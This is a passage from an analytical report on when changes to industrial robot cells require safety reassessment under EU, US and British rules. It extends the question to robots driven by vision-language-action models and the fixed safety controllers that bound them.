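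Raising the speed to 2 metres per second increases an existing risk, because a person walking through the gate can now reach the arm before it stops. This case resembles the sorting conveyor, but the arm maker's approval of higher speeds doesn't help here because the integrator placed the gate for 1.2 metres per second. If the factory moves the gate further away, the change is probably not substantial, because no device is added. If there is no room to move the gate, the factory can fit a lock that keeps it shut until the arm has stopped. The speed increase becomes a substantial modification if the controller has no provision for such a lock. A sheet that leaves the gripper at the higher speed also carries nearly three times the energy, so the factory has to check the fence again.

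Replacing the fence with a scanner is very probably a substantial modification, because the controller must process the scanner's signals and use them to slow or stop the arm. It may not be if the integrator had already prepared the controller for a scanner. A factory that took the fence down and installed nothing would still have the same duties, because the definition depends on what the change requires, not on what the factory installs. Whoever does the work becomes the manufacturer of the cell and can normally declare its conformity without an outside assessor. If the scanner recognised people using machine learning that keeps evolving, a notified body would have to assess that component.

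The definition has no rule for adding up changes. Müller advises companies to assess each change in a project separately, so that a minor change does not unexpectedly lead to a reassessment, and van der Heijden and van Leeuwen also split a combined project in two before they assess it. This is reasonable for unrelated changes, but not for the sheet metal and the removal of the fence. Whoever assesses the scanner has to start from the cell as it now stands, so the factory needs records of every earlier change, including those that were not substantial.

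### Broader tests

The draft regulation had a wider trigger than the final one. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) noted that owners commonly modify machines to add a function or improve performance, that the modified machines may no longer meet the safety requirements, and that the directive did not deal with this. The draft definition, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2023) reproduces, covered any physical or digital change that the manufacturer had not foreseen and because of which compliance "may be affected". Article 17 of the final regulation keeps almost the same wording for importers and distributors. Under the draft, the sheet metal, the higher speed and the scanner would all have counted as substantial modifications, and the new path might have too unless the integrator had foreseen it.

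According to the Blue Guide, the EU's non-binding handbook on its product rules, a product may count as new after major changes that aim to alter its original performance, use or design, and the person who makes the changes then becomes the manufacturer. *Wesentliche Veränderungen von Produkten* (2023), a leaflet from DGUV Test, the testing arm of Germany's accident insurers, quotes this passage. An older version, which BMAS quotes, added that the changes must significantly affect compliance and that authorities should decide case by case. Switching from cartons to sheet metal is a change of use, so it could make the product count as new under the Blue Guide. But the guide gives no precise test, and the word "may" leaves a factory uncertain. A folder on converting machines from AUVA, an Austrian accident insurer, also lists a change of intended use and an increase in output among its cases.

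Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen wrote their flowchart for the new regulation, yet it leads to a broader result than the regulation's wording. The user works through these decisions:

- whether the project adds new products that need their own declarations
- whether the work is only repair or maintenance that leaves compliance intact
- whether the change is physical, digital or neither
- whether the original maker foresaw it
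- whether it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk

In the guideline's flowchart, a new hazard or a higher risk leads directly to the result "substantial". The guideline mentions that a substantial modification typically requires guards and stability measures, but the flowchart has no step that checks for them. In one example, an owner adapts a pallet-wrapping machine to take 60-kilogram rolls of foil instead of 20-kilogram ones. The guideline counts this as substantial because lifting such a roll is an ergonomic hazard. Under Article 3(16), the owner could argue that the change is not substantial, because a hoist would solve the problem and a hoist is not a guard.

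The flowchart has a separate branch for digital changes. If the changed software performs a safety function, van der Heijden and van Leeuwen treat it as a safety component, which needs its own conformity assessment and declaration even if the modification of the machine is not substantial. One of their examples is the replacement of a safety controller that its maker no longer supports. The machine does exactly what it did before, but someone still has to declare the reprogrammed safety software compliant. In another example, a worker is nearly hurt after entering a robot palletiser through the conveyor opening, and the owner adds better fencing and a light curtain. This change is not substantial because it increases no risk, but the new software that reads the light curtain still needs an assessment.

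This branch is useful because it focuses on the part of a digital change that matters most for safety, but its legal basis is uncertain. The regulation defines a safety component as something "independently placed on the market". Software supplied by an outside firm may fit that description, but a safety program that a factory's technician writes for the factory's own cell is never placed on the market.

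### Is the final wording too narrow?

The Commission's own proposal contains a good argument that the test is too narrow. Some of the market surveillance authorities it consulted wanted a new conformity assessment and a new CE marking after any software update that affects safety and that the maker had left out of its risk assessment. Under the final definition, such an update requires these only if it also calls for reworked safety controls or a stronger machine. They are not required if an update makes a robot faster and the factory responds by moving a fence, or if an update creates a new hazard and the remedy is training and protective gloves. The modifier chooses the remedy and judges the result, and has a financial reason to prefer remedies that keep the update below the threshold.

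The usual reply is that a broader rule would discourage owners from improving old machines. Under the 2021 draft, the owner of the robot palletiser might have had to reassess the whole cell to current standards after adding a light curtain that made it safer. Some owners would leave the opening as it was to avoid that expense.

*Anwendung des CRA auf Bestandsmaschinen / Bewertung Wesentlicher Änderungen* (2026), from the German machine tool manufacturers' association VDW, makes a related argument about the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements. That law's definition of a substantial modification does count a change of intended purpose. VDW warns that misreading the law's consequences would lead factories to buy new machines from outside the EU instead of modernising the ones they have. It says a full reassessment would bring in every other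 law that requires a CE marking, and that in many cases an older machine cannot meet newer environmental rules. VDW proposes exempting the original maker, whom the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out of the relevant article, rather than changing the definition. Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation has no such exception, so an original maker who substantially modifies a machine in the field has to assess it again like anyone else.

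VDW's members sell and rebuild machines, so they have an interest in the answer, but Müller's experience with costs supports the same conclusion. The argument is weaker as a defence of the exact wording. BMAS already exempts protective equipment that makes a machine safer without enabling new functions, and a legislator could write that exemption into a broad definition. Owners could then fit light curtains without reassessing the machine, but would still have to reassess a cell that switches from handling cartons to sheet metal. Such an exemption can't remove the cost of bringing a whole old machine up to current standards when its use changes, and for a factory with thirty-year-old equipment this cost is probably the stronger reason for a narrow rule.

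### What applies before and after 20 January 2027

Machinery that goes on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The directive also covers a used machine changed so much that it counts as new, but no precise criteria can settle every case, according to the Commission's guide to the directive, quoted by BMAS. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen think firms can already use the new definition, since nothing in the directive conflicts with it. A robot cell from 2015 that a factory substantially modifies in February 2027 should fall under the regulation, because the law then treats it as a new machine.

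Firms will probably start applying the definition of substantial modification without official guidance. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the new guide on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, but not substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported "slow progress" on that subject after two meetings in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The Commission expected to publish the full guide, which will not be binding, by the end of 2026.

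In the meantime Müller recommends the older aids, including the German BMAS paper and a seven-step plan from BG RCI, the German accident insurer for the raw materials and chemical industry. A company can use the plan to check a project before work starts. A factory that follows the BMAS paper and one that follows the Dutch flowchart could reach opposite conclusions about the same change, such as raising a robot's speed and moving the gate to compensate.

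### When the change is not substantial

A factory that decides a change is not substantial still has to keep the machine safe. EU Directive 2009/104/EC sets minimum safety requirements for the equipment employees use at work, from hand tools to robot cells. It also covers rented machines and machines older than the CE marking. Member states may add stricter rules, such as periodic inspections or an inspection each time equipment moves to a new site.

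When a change is not substantial, there is no new manufacturer, so responsibility falls to the employer. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen expect the employer to do a risk assessment of the change, test every safety function, update the instructions and retrain the operators. They also strongly recommend a modification file that describes the machine before and after the change and includes the test reports and the reasons the change was not substantial. The employer remains responsible for the result even if it hires a firm to do the conversion.

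According to BMAS, employers in Germany must assess the hazards after every change to a machine, not only after a substantial one. This duty covers most of the changes that Article 3(16) does not count as substantial. The factory has to assess the new path, the sheet metal and the higher speed for the safety of its own workers, even if none of them leads to a new declaration of conformity. The same duty covers the hoist for the heavy foil rolls and the gloves for handling sheet metal. But the new assessment goes into the factory's own files, and no outsider sees it beforehand unless national law requires an inspection. Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen describe an authority asking for a machine's technical documents after a serious accident in which it suspects the machine played a part.

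## Workplace duties in the United States and Britain, and accidents that followed a change

For robot safety, the United States relies mainly on the employer's duty to its workers, where Europe relies on declarations and conformity assessments. A firm can sell a robot arm or install a finished cell without declaring to any authority that it meets safety requirements, and no federal rule treats a factory that modifies the cell as its manufacturer. The factory has to keep its workers safe before and after the change, and an inspector may later check whether it did.

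### General rules instead of a robot rule

OSHA has no specific standards for the robotics industry, so its inspectors apply general workplace rules. The machine guarding rule requires employers to protect workers from moving parts. The lockout rule requires them to cut and lock off a machine's power before anyone services it. For hazards that no rule covers, OSHA relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

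The guarding rule applies at all times, so it needs no reassessment trigger. If the arm in the example cell now moves so fast that someone walking through the gate can reach it before it stops, the factory is in breach from the first shift, regardless of its paperwork. The lockout rule does have a trigger, but only for training. Employers must retrain workers when a change in machines, equipment or processes presents a new hazard. An electromagnetic gripper would probably count, because cutting the power, the normal way to make a robot safe to approach, could make it drop a sheet of metal on the technician.

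The general duty clause is harder to enforce because OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible way to reduce it existed. Mehta (2025), in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*, describes the American robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, as voluntary but falling under the clause. In practice this gives the standard some legal force, because an inspector can point to it as evidence that the industry knew about a hazard and how to deal with it.

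This arrangement will probably last for a while. NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, asked in November 2026 which hazards humanoid robots pose to workers, but Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the request proposes no new rules.

### What a careful employer does after a change

Until recently the American standard gave little help to a factory that changed its own robot cell. The 2012 edition of R15.06 covered the whole supply chain but had no requirements or guidance for the user, as the Robotic Industries Association (RIA, 2019) pointed out. The association published a technical report to fill the gap, with sections on reviewing the risk assessment, modifying equipment and managing change. Such a report can't contain binding requirements, even for a firm that has promised to follow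 the standard.

The 2025 edition adds a Part 3 for users. Parts 1 and 2 adopt ISO 10218, while Part 3 is a North American addition, approved on 7 October 2025. According to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026), experts from the United States and Canada wrote it to cover user requirements that the ISO standards leave out. Robotics and Automation News (2026) explains that Part 3 was added because factories keep modifying their cells, and the risk often comes from how they use, reconfigure or maintain a robot. Part 3 sets out users' responsibilities for operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices.

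The standard also encourages firms to keep records. Roush (2026), in *What Should Quality Professionals Know About the Updated U.S. Robot Safety Standard?*, lists risk assessments, validation procedures, system configurations, change management documents and inspection records. Roush, who manages robot standards at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the publisher of R15.06, says it is important to trace changes because software updates and new processes alter a robot system over time.

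OSHA's manual for inspectors is more specific about timing, although it still refers to the 2012 edition. It calls for a review of the risk assessment if the robot application changes, and inspectors should check that the factory has assessed any new or modified task before workers carry it out. For robots that may touch people, OSHA wants the user to check periodically that nobody has raised the speed limit and that the workpiece has not changed.

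The manual also calls for a team that includes workers to do the assessment and for every member to sign the result. No one should start a hazardous task until the team has validated the assessment and the employer has trained the workers on it. If a measure doesn't work or workers stop using it, the job should stop until the team has revised the assessment.

Outside checks come mainly from the customer. OSHA advises employers to require compliance with the standard in the integrator's contract and to verify it when the robot cell is installed. A factory that changes its own cell has no customer to check the work, so its safety staff are the only people likely to review the change before an accident or an inspection.

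Mobile robots, which drive themselves around a site, need safety checks after a wider range of changes. A3's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) covers their users and emphasises managing changes to the surroundings as well as to the robot application. If a warehouse opens a new door onto a robot's route, people can step out in front of the robot even though neither it nor its program has changed.

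### Management of change

American law has a strict rule about changes, but it applies to plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Safety engineers usually trace the practice behind it, called management of change, to an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974.

The plant had six reactors in a row, each slightly lower than the one before, so that hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, could flow down the line. In late March the staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed it and connected the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The pipe had to be bent because the two reactors stood at different heights, and flexible bellows joined it to the reactor at each end. The staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and take the pressure, but not how the pressure would push on a bent pipe between two bellows. Their only drawing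 was in chalk on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left and nobody had replaced him, and no one on site had the training to see the problem.

The pipe held for two months, then burst and released tens of tonnes of cyclohexane, which exploded and killed 28 people. The official inquiry blamed the pipe rather than the original design of the reactors, though some engineers have since argued for other causes. A small group of people had altered a plant that worked, under pressure to restart it, and nobody was required to review the change.

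OSHA's rule came in 1992, after the disaster at Bhopal in India in 1984 and an explosion in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989. DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Energy Department handbook, reprints the text. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. Washington State uses the same wording in its own rule, the Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change*. Before any change, the procedures must address:

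- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

Workers affected by the change must also be told about it and trained before the process restarts. How long the change will last matters because temporary fixes, like the pipe at Flixborough, can easily go unreviewed.

The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A worn valve can be swapped for another of the same specification without a review, but switching to a valve made of a different steel requires one, even if the engineer is sure it is better.

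In the example cell, a new gripper of the same model would be a replacement in kind, but the new path, the magnetic gripper, the higher speed and the scanner would each need a written review. Unlike the EU's machinery test, the chemical rule starts with the easy question of whether the new part meets the old specification. The review can be as short as a page for a new path or as long as a full assessment for the scanner. It leads only to an internal decision, so the factory doesn't have to bring the whole cell up to current standards.

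With such a broad trigger, staff must fill in a form for every adjustment, and they may start to do so without thinking, or call a change a replacement in kind to avoid the form. The exemption for replacements in kind also works only if the specification covers everything that matters for safety. If the specification for a gripper gives its size and load but not how quickly it lets go, a replacement can match it and still be dangerous. *Maintenance error*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists replacement items of the wrong specification and safety features left disconnected among common maintenance failures.

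The law firm Fisher Phillips argues in *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* that management of change has become more important outside refineries and chemical plants. However, no OSHA rule requires it for an ordinary robot cell.

### The British duties

Britain has both product rules on the European model and duties on employers. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 (PUWER) are based on the predecessor of EU Directive 2009/104/EC. They require employers to make sure that equipment is suitable for the purpose they use it for, and to use it only for operations it suits. A factory that switches from cartons to sheet metal must check whether the robot cell suits the new job, even if it has not altered the machine. The EU's definition of a substantial modification does not include this suitability requirement.

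PUWER also requires an inspection after exceptional circumstances that could make equipment unsafe. Official guidance gives major modifications and a substantial change in the nature of use as examples. If a machine's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it again after it is moved to a new location. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 also require employers to review a risk assessment after a significant change in the matters it covers. Employers arrange these inspections and reviews themselves, and HSE inspectors can order an employer to improve a machine or stop using it.

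### Do changes cause accidents?

The best-known figures come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a study of failures in control systems, the electronics and software that run machines and industrial plant. HSE analysed 34 incidents and classified each by the stage of the system's life at which its primary cause arose. The guide describes 12 of them as case studies and summarises the rest. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, from which the number of incidents for each stage can be calculated.

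| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The widely repeated claim that a fifth of these incidents came from later changes is therefore correct, but it rests on only seven of 34 incidents. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 10 and 37 per cent, and accidents that reach a regulator are not a random sample. The incidents are also old, because HSE kept the analysis from the first edition of 1995, though it says the findings remain valid. The study did not count the control systems that firms changed without trouble, so it can't show that a changed system is more dangerous than an unchanged one.

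In 15 incidents, the largest group in the table, the specification was inadequate, so the fault existed before any change. A review limited to what a change affects would probably miss such a fault, while a reassessment of the whole machine might find it. This is an argument for the EU's demanding treatment of single machines, although it doesn't reduce the cost.

Deaths involving robots are rare. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne of NIOSH found 41 in 26 years of national records of fatal work injuries. Roughly four-fifths involved stationary robots. In about the same share, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, and many of these workers were doing maintenance on the robot. This agrees with the older Swedish and Japanese findings that many robot accidents happen outside normal production.

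These figures mostly concern the danger to technicians, who can be hit while repairing or reprogramming a robot. A change can also endanger an operator weeks later, if the new program makes the robot do something the fence was not designed for. Lockout, low speed and a switch that must be held for the arm to move protect the technician, but only a new assessment of the finished cell would protect the operator. It is unclear from Layne's count how many of the 41 deaths were of operators hit after a change.

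None of the four accidents that OSHA's manual describes clearly followed a change. In one, the arm struck a worker during programming, possibly because the worker did not know the program or had no holding switch. In another, a man who had gone in to do maintenance was pinned against a "safety pole". In the third, someone accidentally switched on a robot that a colleague was servicing. In the fourth, while the robot was in automatic mode, a service worker wiped a dirty reflector that a light sensor relied on. The sensor began to work again and signalled the robot to continue, and the arm hit him.

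It is hard to find a well-documented case of a robot injuring someone because its job, tool or program had been changed. Such accidents may be rare, or investigators may record what the worker was doing and which guard was missing without asking when the cell was last altered. If a factory raised an arm's speed in March and the arm hit someone at the gate in June, investigators could well attribute the accident to "inadequate guarding". Flixborough remains a much clearer example of a change that killed people, because a public inquiry reconstructed the change in detail.

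### Whether employers reassess

Neither OSHA nor HSE appears to publish figures on how often factories reassess a robot cell after changing it. In the United States, this is partly because no rule specifically requires a robot risk assessment. An inspector who finds none will usually cite the employer for poor guarding or failure to lock out the power, so the missing assessment doesn't appear in the statistics as a separate violation.

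The limited evidence suggests that compliance is patchy. OSHA expects regular inspections to deal with undocumented changes as well as documented ones, and it warns that pressure to restart production leads people to skip safety steps. Steve Shaw, a specialist inspector at HSE, described a study of around 100 serious incidents in an article published by the Society of Operations Engineers. Three-quarters of the incidents were within the control of the organisation legally responsible for safety, and in 30 per cent of those, isolating the machinery from its power would have prevented the accident. Shaw also thought that a risk assessment would have prevented many of them, but gave no figure. The study covers machinery generally and does not separate out accidents that followed a change.

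In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people who were working in or near temporary trailers, even though the refinery was legally bound by OSHA's management of change rule. The US Chemical Safety Board found that staff had started a review of the plan to place one of the trailers there, but people moved into it before the refinery had completed the actions that the review called for.

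The penalties may be too small to change this. In 2025 OSHA could fine an employer at most $16,550 for a serious violation, and about ten times as much for a wilful or repeated one. By Roush's figures, North American companies ordered 36,766 robots worth $2.25 billion that year, or about $61,000 each. A fine of about a quarter of the price of one robot, imposed only after an inspection, gives an employer little reason to stop a production line for a reassessment. Compensation claims and insurance premiums probably influence employers more.

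### Could an organisation that uses AI carry the same duty?

Robots have killed few people in the United States under this system, but that is limited evidence that the duty works. Fences keep most workers away from most robots, and Roush, whose association represents the automation industry, credits strict standards for robots having a better safety record than other machinery. Nobody has compared factories that reassess after changes with factories that don't. The more modest conclusion is that a duty on the user can work when the user can see and control the hazard. An employer decides who enters the cell, can switch the robot off, and usually has the integrator's handbook to check a change against.

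A company that uses an AI model has less control. A hospital that uses an AI assistant to sort patients by urgency knows when it has rewritten the assistant's instructions or connected new records, but it may not know when its supplier has altered the model. To meet the duty, the hospital would need notice of such changes and enough time with the old version to establish a baseline by running both versions on the same past cases.

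Enforcement after harm also depends on someone noticing the harm. American employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours and an amputation within 24. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by a CV-sorting tool usually does not know it. The fault shows up only when someone compares many decisions, because a single rejection looks the same whether or not the tool is fair. The company would therefore have to log each decision with the model version, instructions and tools in use at the time, and a regulator would need the power to examine those logs before anyone complains.

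The regulator would also need a standard like R15.06 to refer to. OSHA can invoke the general duty clause because the robot industry has written down which hazards it recognises and what to do about them. A school that turns a general chatbot into a tutor has much less agreed guidance to follow, so it could more easily argue that it could not have known about a particular risk.

Management of change looks easier to transfer than the rest. Before a company changes the model, instructions, tools, data or filters, it can write down the reason for the change, what could go wrong, who approved it and how the new version did on a fixed set of test cases. For a small edit this might take an hour. But the exemption for a replacement in kind would rarely apply to a new model, because nobody has a specification complete enough to show that two models are equivalent.

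The larger the possible harm, the earlier a regulator needs to act. Robots usually injure one person at a time, so inspectors and standards committees can learn from each accident. An accident at a chemical plant can kill dozens, and OSHA requires these plants to review changes before making them. A company that gives a model control of a water treatment plant is more like a chemical plant operator, so a duty enforced only after an accident would suit it poorly.

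## Robots run by general-purpose models, where a new instruction is a new task

So far the robot and the AI model have been separate products. A growing number of robots now run on a general-purpose model, and anyone allowed to talk to one can give it a new job in a sentence. Because no technician has to write a program, the factory loses the point at which it would normally stop and reassess safety.

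### From a sentence to a movement

These robots usually run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and a typed or spoken instruction and puts out movement commands. Developers normally start from a model that already handles images and text. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering the robot by remote control. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one such model from the company Physical Intelligence. When someone tells a robot to clean the kitchen, the process runs roughly like this:

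1. Cameras on the robot's front and wrists supply images, and the joints report their positions.
2. A high-level model breaks the instruction into steps, such as "open the fridge door".
3. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look once the step is done.
4. The main model, with about five billion parameters, processes all of this. Its smaller part, the "action expert", starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements.
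5. The robot's ordinary motor controller carries out the movements, usually at 50 commands a second, and the main model predicts the next sequence from fresh images.

Nobody writes the arm's path or can read it in advance. The same instruction can produce different paths because the images and random numbers differ. The prompt can also set how the arm does the work. Ai and colleagues labelled their training recordings by speed and quality, so a user can ask for a fast performance, whereas in the example cell the factory had to change a setting to make the arm faster.

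### Tasks the robots never practised

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data. It succeeds 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them.

In one experiment, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are heavy industrial arms from Universal Robots. The researchers had collected laundry-folding data mostly on small, light arms and none on the UR5e. The model succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators who steered the same arms by remote control and had never folded shirts with them. Operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper towards the cloth, but the model moved the UR5e grippers in from straight above, which suits the shape of those arms better.

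The robot needs coaching on longer jobs. It fails when asked outright to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but a person can talk it through the steps. After the researchers trained the high-level model on records of such sessions, the robot did the jobs alone about as well as it had with a coach.

Other results are more modest. *Zero-WAM* (2026) presents a system that copies a task from a video of a person doing it. The paper reports an average success rate of 46.95 per cent on seven unfamiliar tasks in simulation, 29.5 percentage points above the comparison system's rate. According to *MotorMind* (2026), moving a robot model to a new task or body commonly still takes fresh demonstrations and further training.

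The amount of further training needed is shrinking, though. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a small Google DeepMind model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), gives final success rates of 75.6 per cent on one new robot and 53.3 per cent on another, and lists unfamiliar tasks as a known weakness. The product page for the larger model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, advertises its ability to perform tasks it has not been trained on. Parada describes the larger model controlling a humanoid robot as it walks to a table, fetches a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf.

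For safety, whether a robot attempts a task matters more than how often it succeeds. An arm that fails to fold a shirt still moves and can hit a person standing next to it.

Firms already use these robots for paid work. Physical Intelligence reports that an earlier model packed real customer orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, on robots from the company Ultra. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers in a test programme upload their own data, fine-tune its models and use them on their own robots, with the models running in the cloud.

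### Why "the task changed" is no longer an event

When someone sets up a new task in an ordinary robot cell, they write a program, save a file and perhaps fit a gripper. These changes leave traces, so an inspector can ask when they were made and who assessed them. A warehouse worker who talks to a robot might give it dozens of slightly different instructions in a shift, and the high-level model then adds steps that nobody specified. Parada describes task sequences that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

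It is also hard to tell which tasks are new. Ai and colleagues say their training data is too large and varied for them to determine which tasks are unfamiliar to the model. Wiping headphones may be new, or the model may have learned something very similar under another label. A rule that required reassessment for new tasks would therefore depend on a distinction that the developers themselves cannot make. The machinery test for a substantial modification would rarely help either, because a maker who sells a robot to follow instructions has planned for new ones.

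Other changes still have a date and a responsible person, as when a firm installs a new version of the model, fine-tunes it, fits a different hand, raises a speed limit or moves the robot to another room. A workable rule has to rely on events like these.

### Limits that hold whatever the model commands

Engineers deal with the problem by separating the part of the robot that chooses movements from the part that limits them. The vision-language-action (VLA) model sends its commands to the ordinary motor controller. A separate safety controller, which runs conventional software with fixed rules, compares the arm's measured speed, force and position with limits set by the integrator. If the arm exceeds a limit, or someone opens the gate, the safety controller stops it. The safety controller accepts no commands from the model, so typed instructions cannot change the limits.

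In the example cell, with the arm's speed limit at its original 1.2 metres per second, the arm stops before a person who walks through the gate can reach it. This holds for every instruction, as long as the integrator measured the stopping time in the worst case, with the arm stretched out and carrying its heaviest load. A worker can tell the robot to stack cartons on the other side of the cell without anyone recalculating the gate's distance. If a worker asks it to hurry, the arm still stays within the speed limit.

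The robot therefore needs a new assessment when its safety limits change, for example when the speed limit goes up to 2 metres per second. An inspector can detect such a change from the checksum of the safety settings. The integrator has to assess the whole permitted space from the start, because the model may send the arm anywhere in it. The integrator also has to set the limits for the most dangerous permitted job, so the robot does harmless jobs more slowly than it could.

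Engineers don't simply train the model to move safely, because its reliability would be hard to show by testing alone. ISO 10218 by default requires performance level d for the function that holds a robot to reduced speed, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. A developer would therefore need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure to show level d. That would take a thousand robots about four months of running day and night, and the count would restart with each new version of the model. Engineers can show the reliability of a conventional safety controller from its design and the known failure rates of its parts instead.

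Google DeepMind recommends this kind of layering in its documentation for the small model, advising firms to add low-level controllers for collision avoidance, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. It also says that its own tests mostly cover stationary two-armed robots. The firm that puts the model into a robot has to supply the rest, much as an integrator does for a bare arm.

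### Hazards that the limits do not catch

A controller that limits speed, force and space treats a two-kilogram carton and a two-kilogram sheet of sharp metal alike, because it has no information about what the robot is holding. In the example cell, the factory had to buy a magnetic gripper before it could handle sheet metal, and the purchase gave somebody a reason to think about safety. A robot with a humanlike hand can pick up either object without a new gripper, so that reason to think about safety is gone too.

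A robot can cause harm without moving fast or pressing hard, for example by putting drain cleaner among the soft drinks or a metal tin in a microwave. The danger comes from what the objects are and where they end up, and the harm can happen after the robot has moved away. This risk can grow as robots get better at following instructions. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 would follow instructions that contradicted its training data, such as putting dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the dish bin, and found it much better at this than earlier models. That makes the robot more useful, but it may also make it more likely to carry out a harmful instruction unless another part of the system blocks it.

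Google DeepMind gives this job to a second model. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe it as a "high-level brain" that plans the work and hands the movements to a VLA. Parada reports a new benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The planning model can also stop the robot when a person comes too close, but Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its robot models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An integrator can use a certified scanner for this instead. No comparable device can recognise poison or work out that a tin does not belong in a microwave, so protection against these hazards depends on a learned model, and nobody has established its failure rate to the standard required of safety functions.

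A firm can reduce the problem by controlling which objects the robot can reach. If a warehouse handles only boxed goods and keeps blades and chemicals elsewhere, the speed, force and space limits cover most of what can go wrong, and a new kind of object, rather than a new instruction, triggers a new assessment. This works much better in a warehouse than in a home kitchen, where the robot has to work with knives and hot pans.

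### Robots that fall when they stop

The safety controller's last resort is to stop the robot, which works well for an arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so it falls if the controller cuts the power. If a rigid rod 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its upper end hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, more than three times the higher speed in the example cell. A real robot could crouch first, but only with its motors powered. The Machinery Regulation requires that an emergency stop not create additional risk, so a humanoid probably needs a stop that keeps the motors powered and monitors the robot's posture.

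Existing standards do not cover this problem for factory robots. When ISO proposed a new standard, it noted that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of robots moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, similarly criticizes standards that assume robots are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing.

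In 2026 ISO listed the new standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which the text can still change a great deal. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an article by Novanta, a company in the working group, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

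The draft applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it covers only the robot itself. A planned Part 2 will cover integrating the robot into an application, which is where ISO 10218 deals with tasks. Firms may therefore have a standard for building a humanoid before they have one for using it. The draft also excludes loads that are dangerous by nature, such as acids and molten metal. A factory that told a robot built to this standard to carry a drum of acid would be using it outside the standard's scope, even if the robot could do it easily.

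Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology and that researchers write much more about physical safety than about standards or cybersecurity. China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including safety and methods for grading a robot's abilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in July 2026.

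### What the Machinery Regulation requires of machines that learn

Part A of Annex I to the European Union's Machinery Regulation lists products that need assessment by a notified body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such a system built in, but then the notified body examines only that system, not the rest of the machine.

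A vision-language-action model (VLA) that only chooses movements is on neither list. If a conventional safety controller enforces the limits, the maker can usually put the whole robot on the market on its own declaration, even though a learned model chooses all its movements. Makers therefore have an incentive to keep the model separate from the safety controller. If the maker replaced the scanner with a learned model that stops the robot near people, that model would be performing a safety function, and a notified body would have to assess it if its behaviour evolves.

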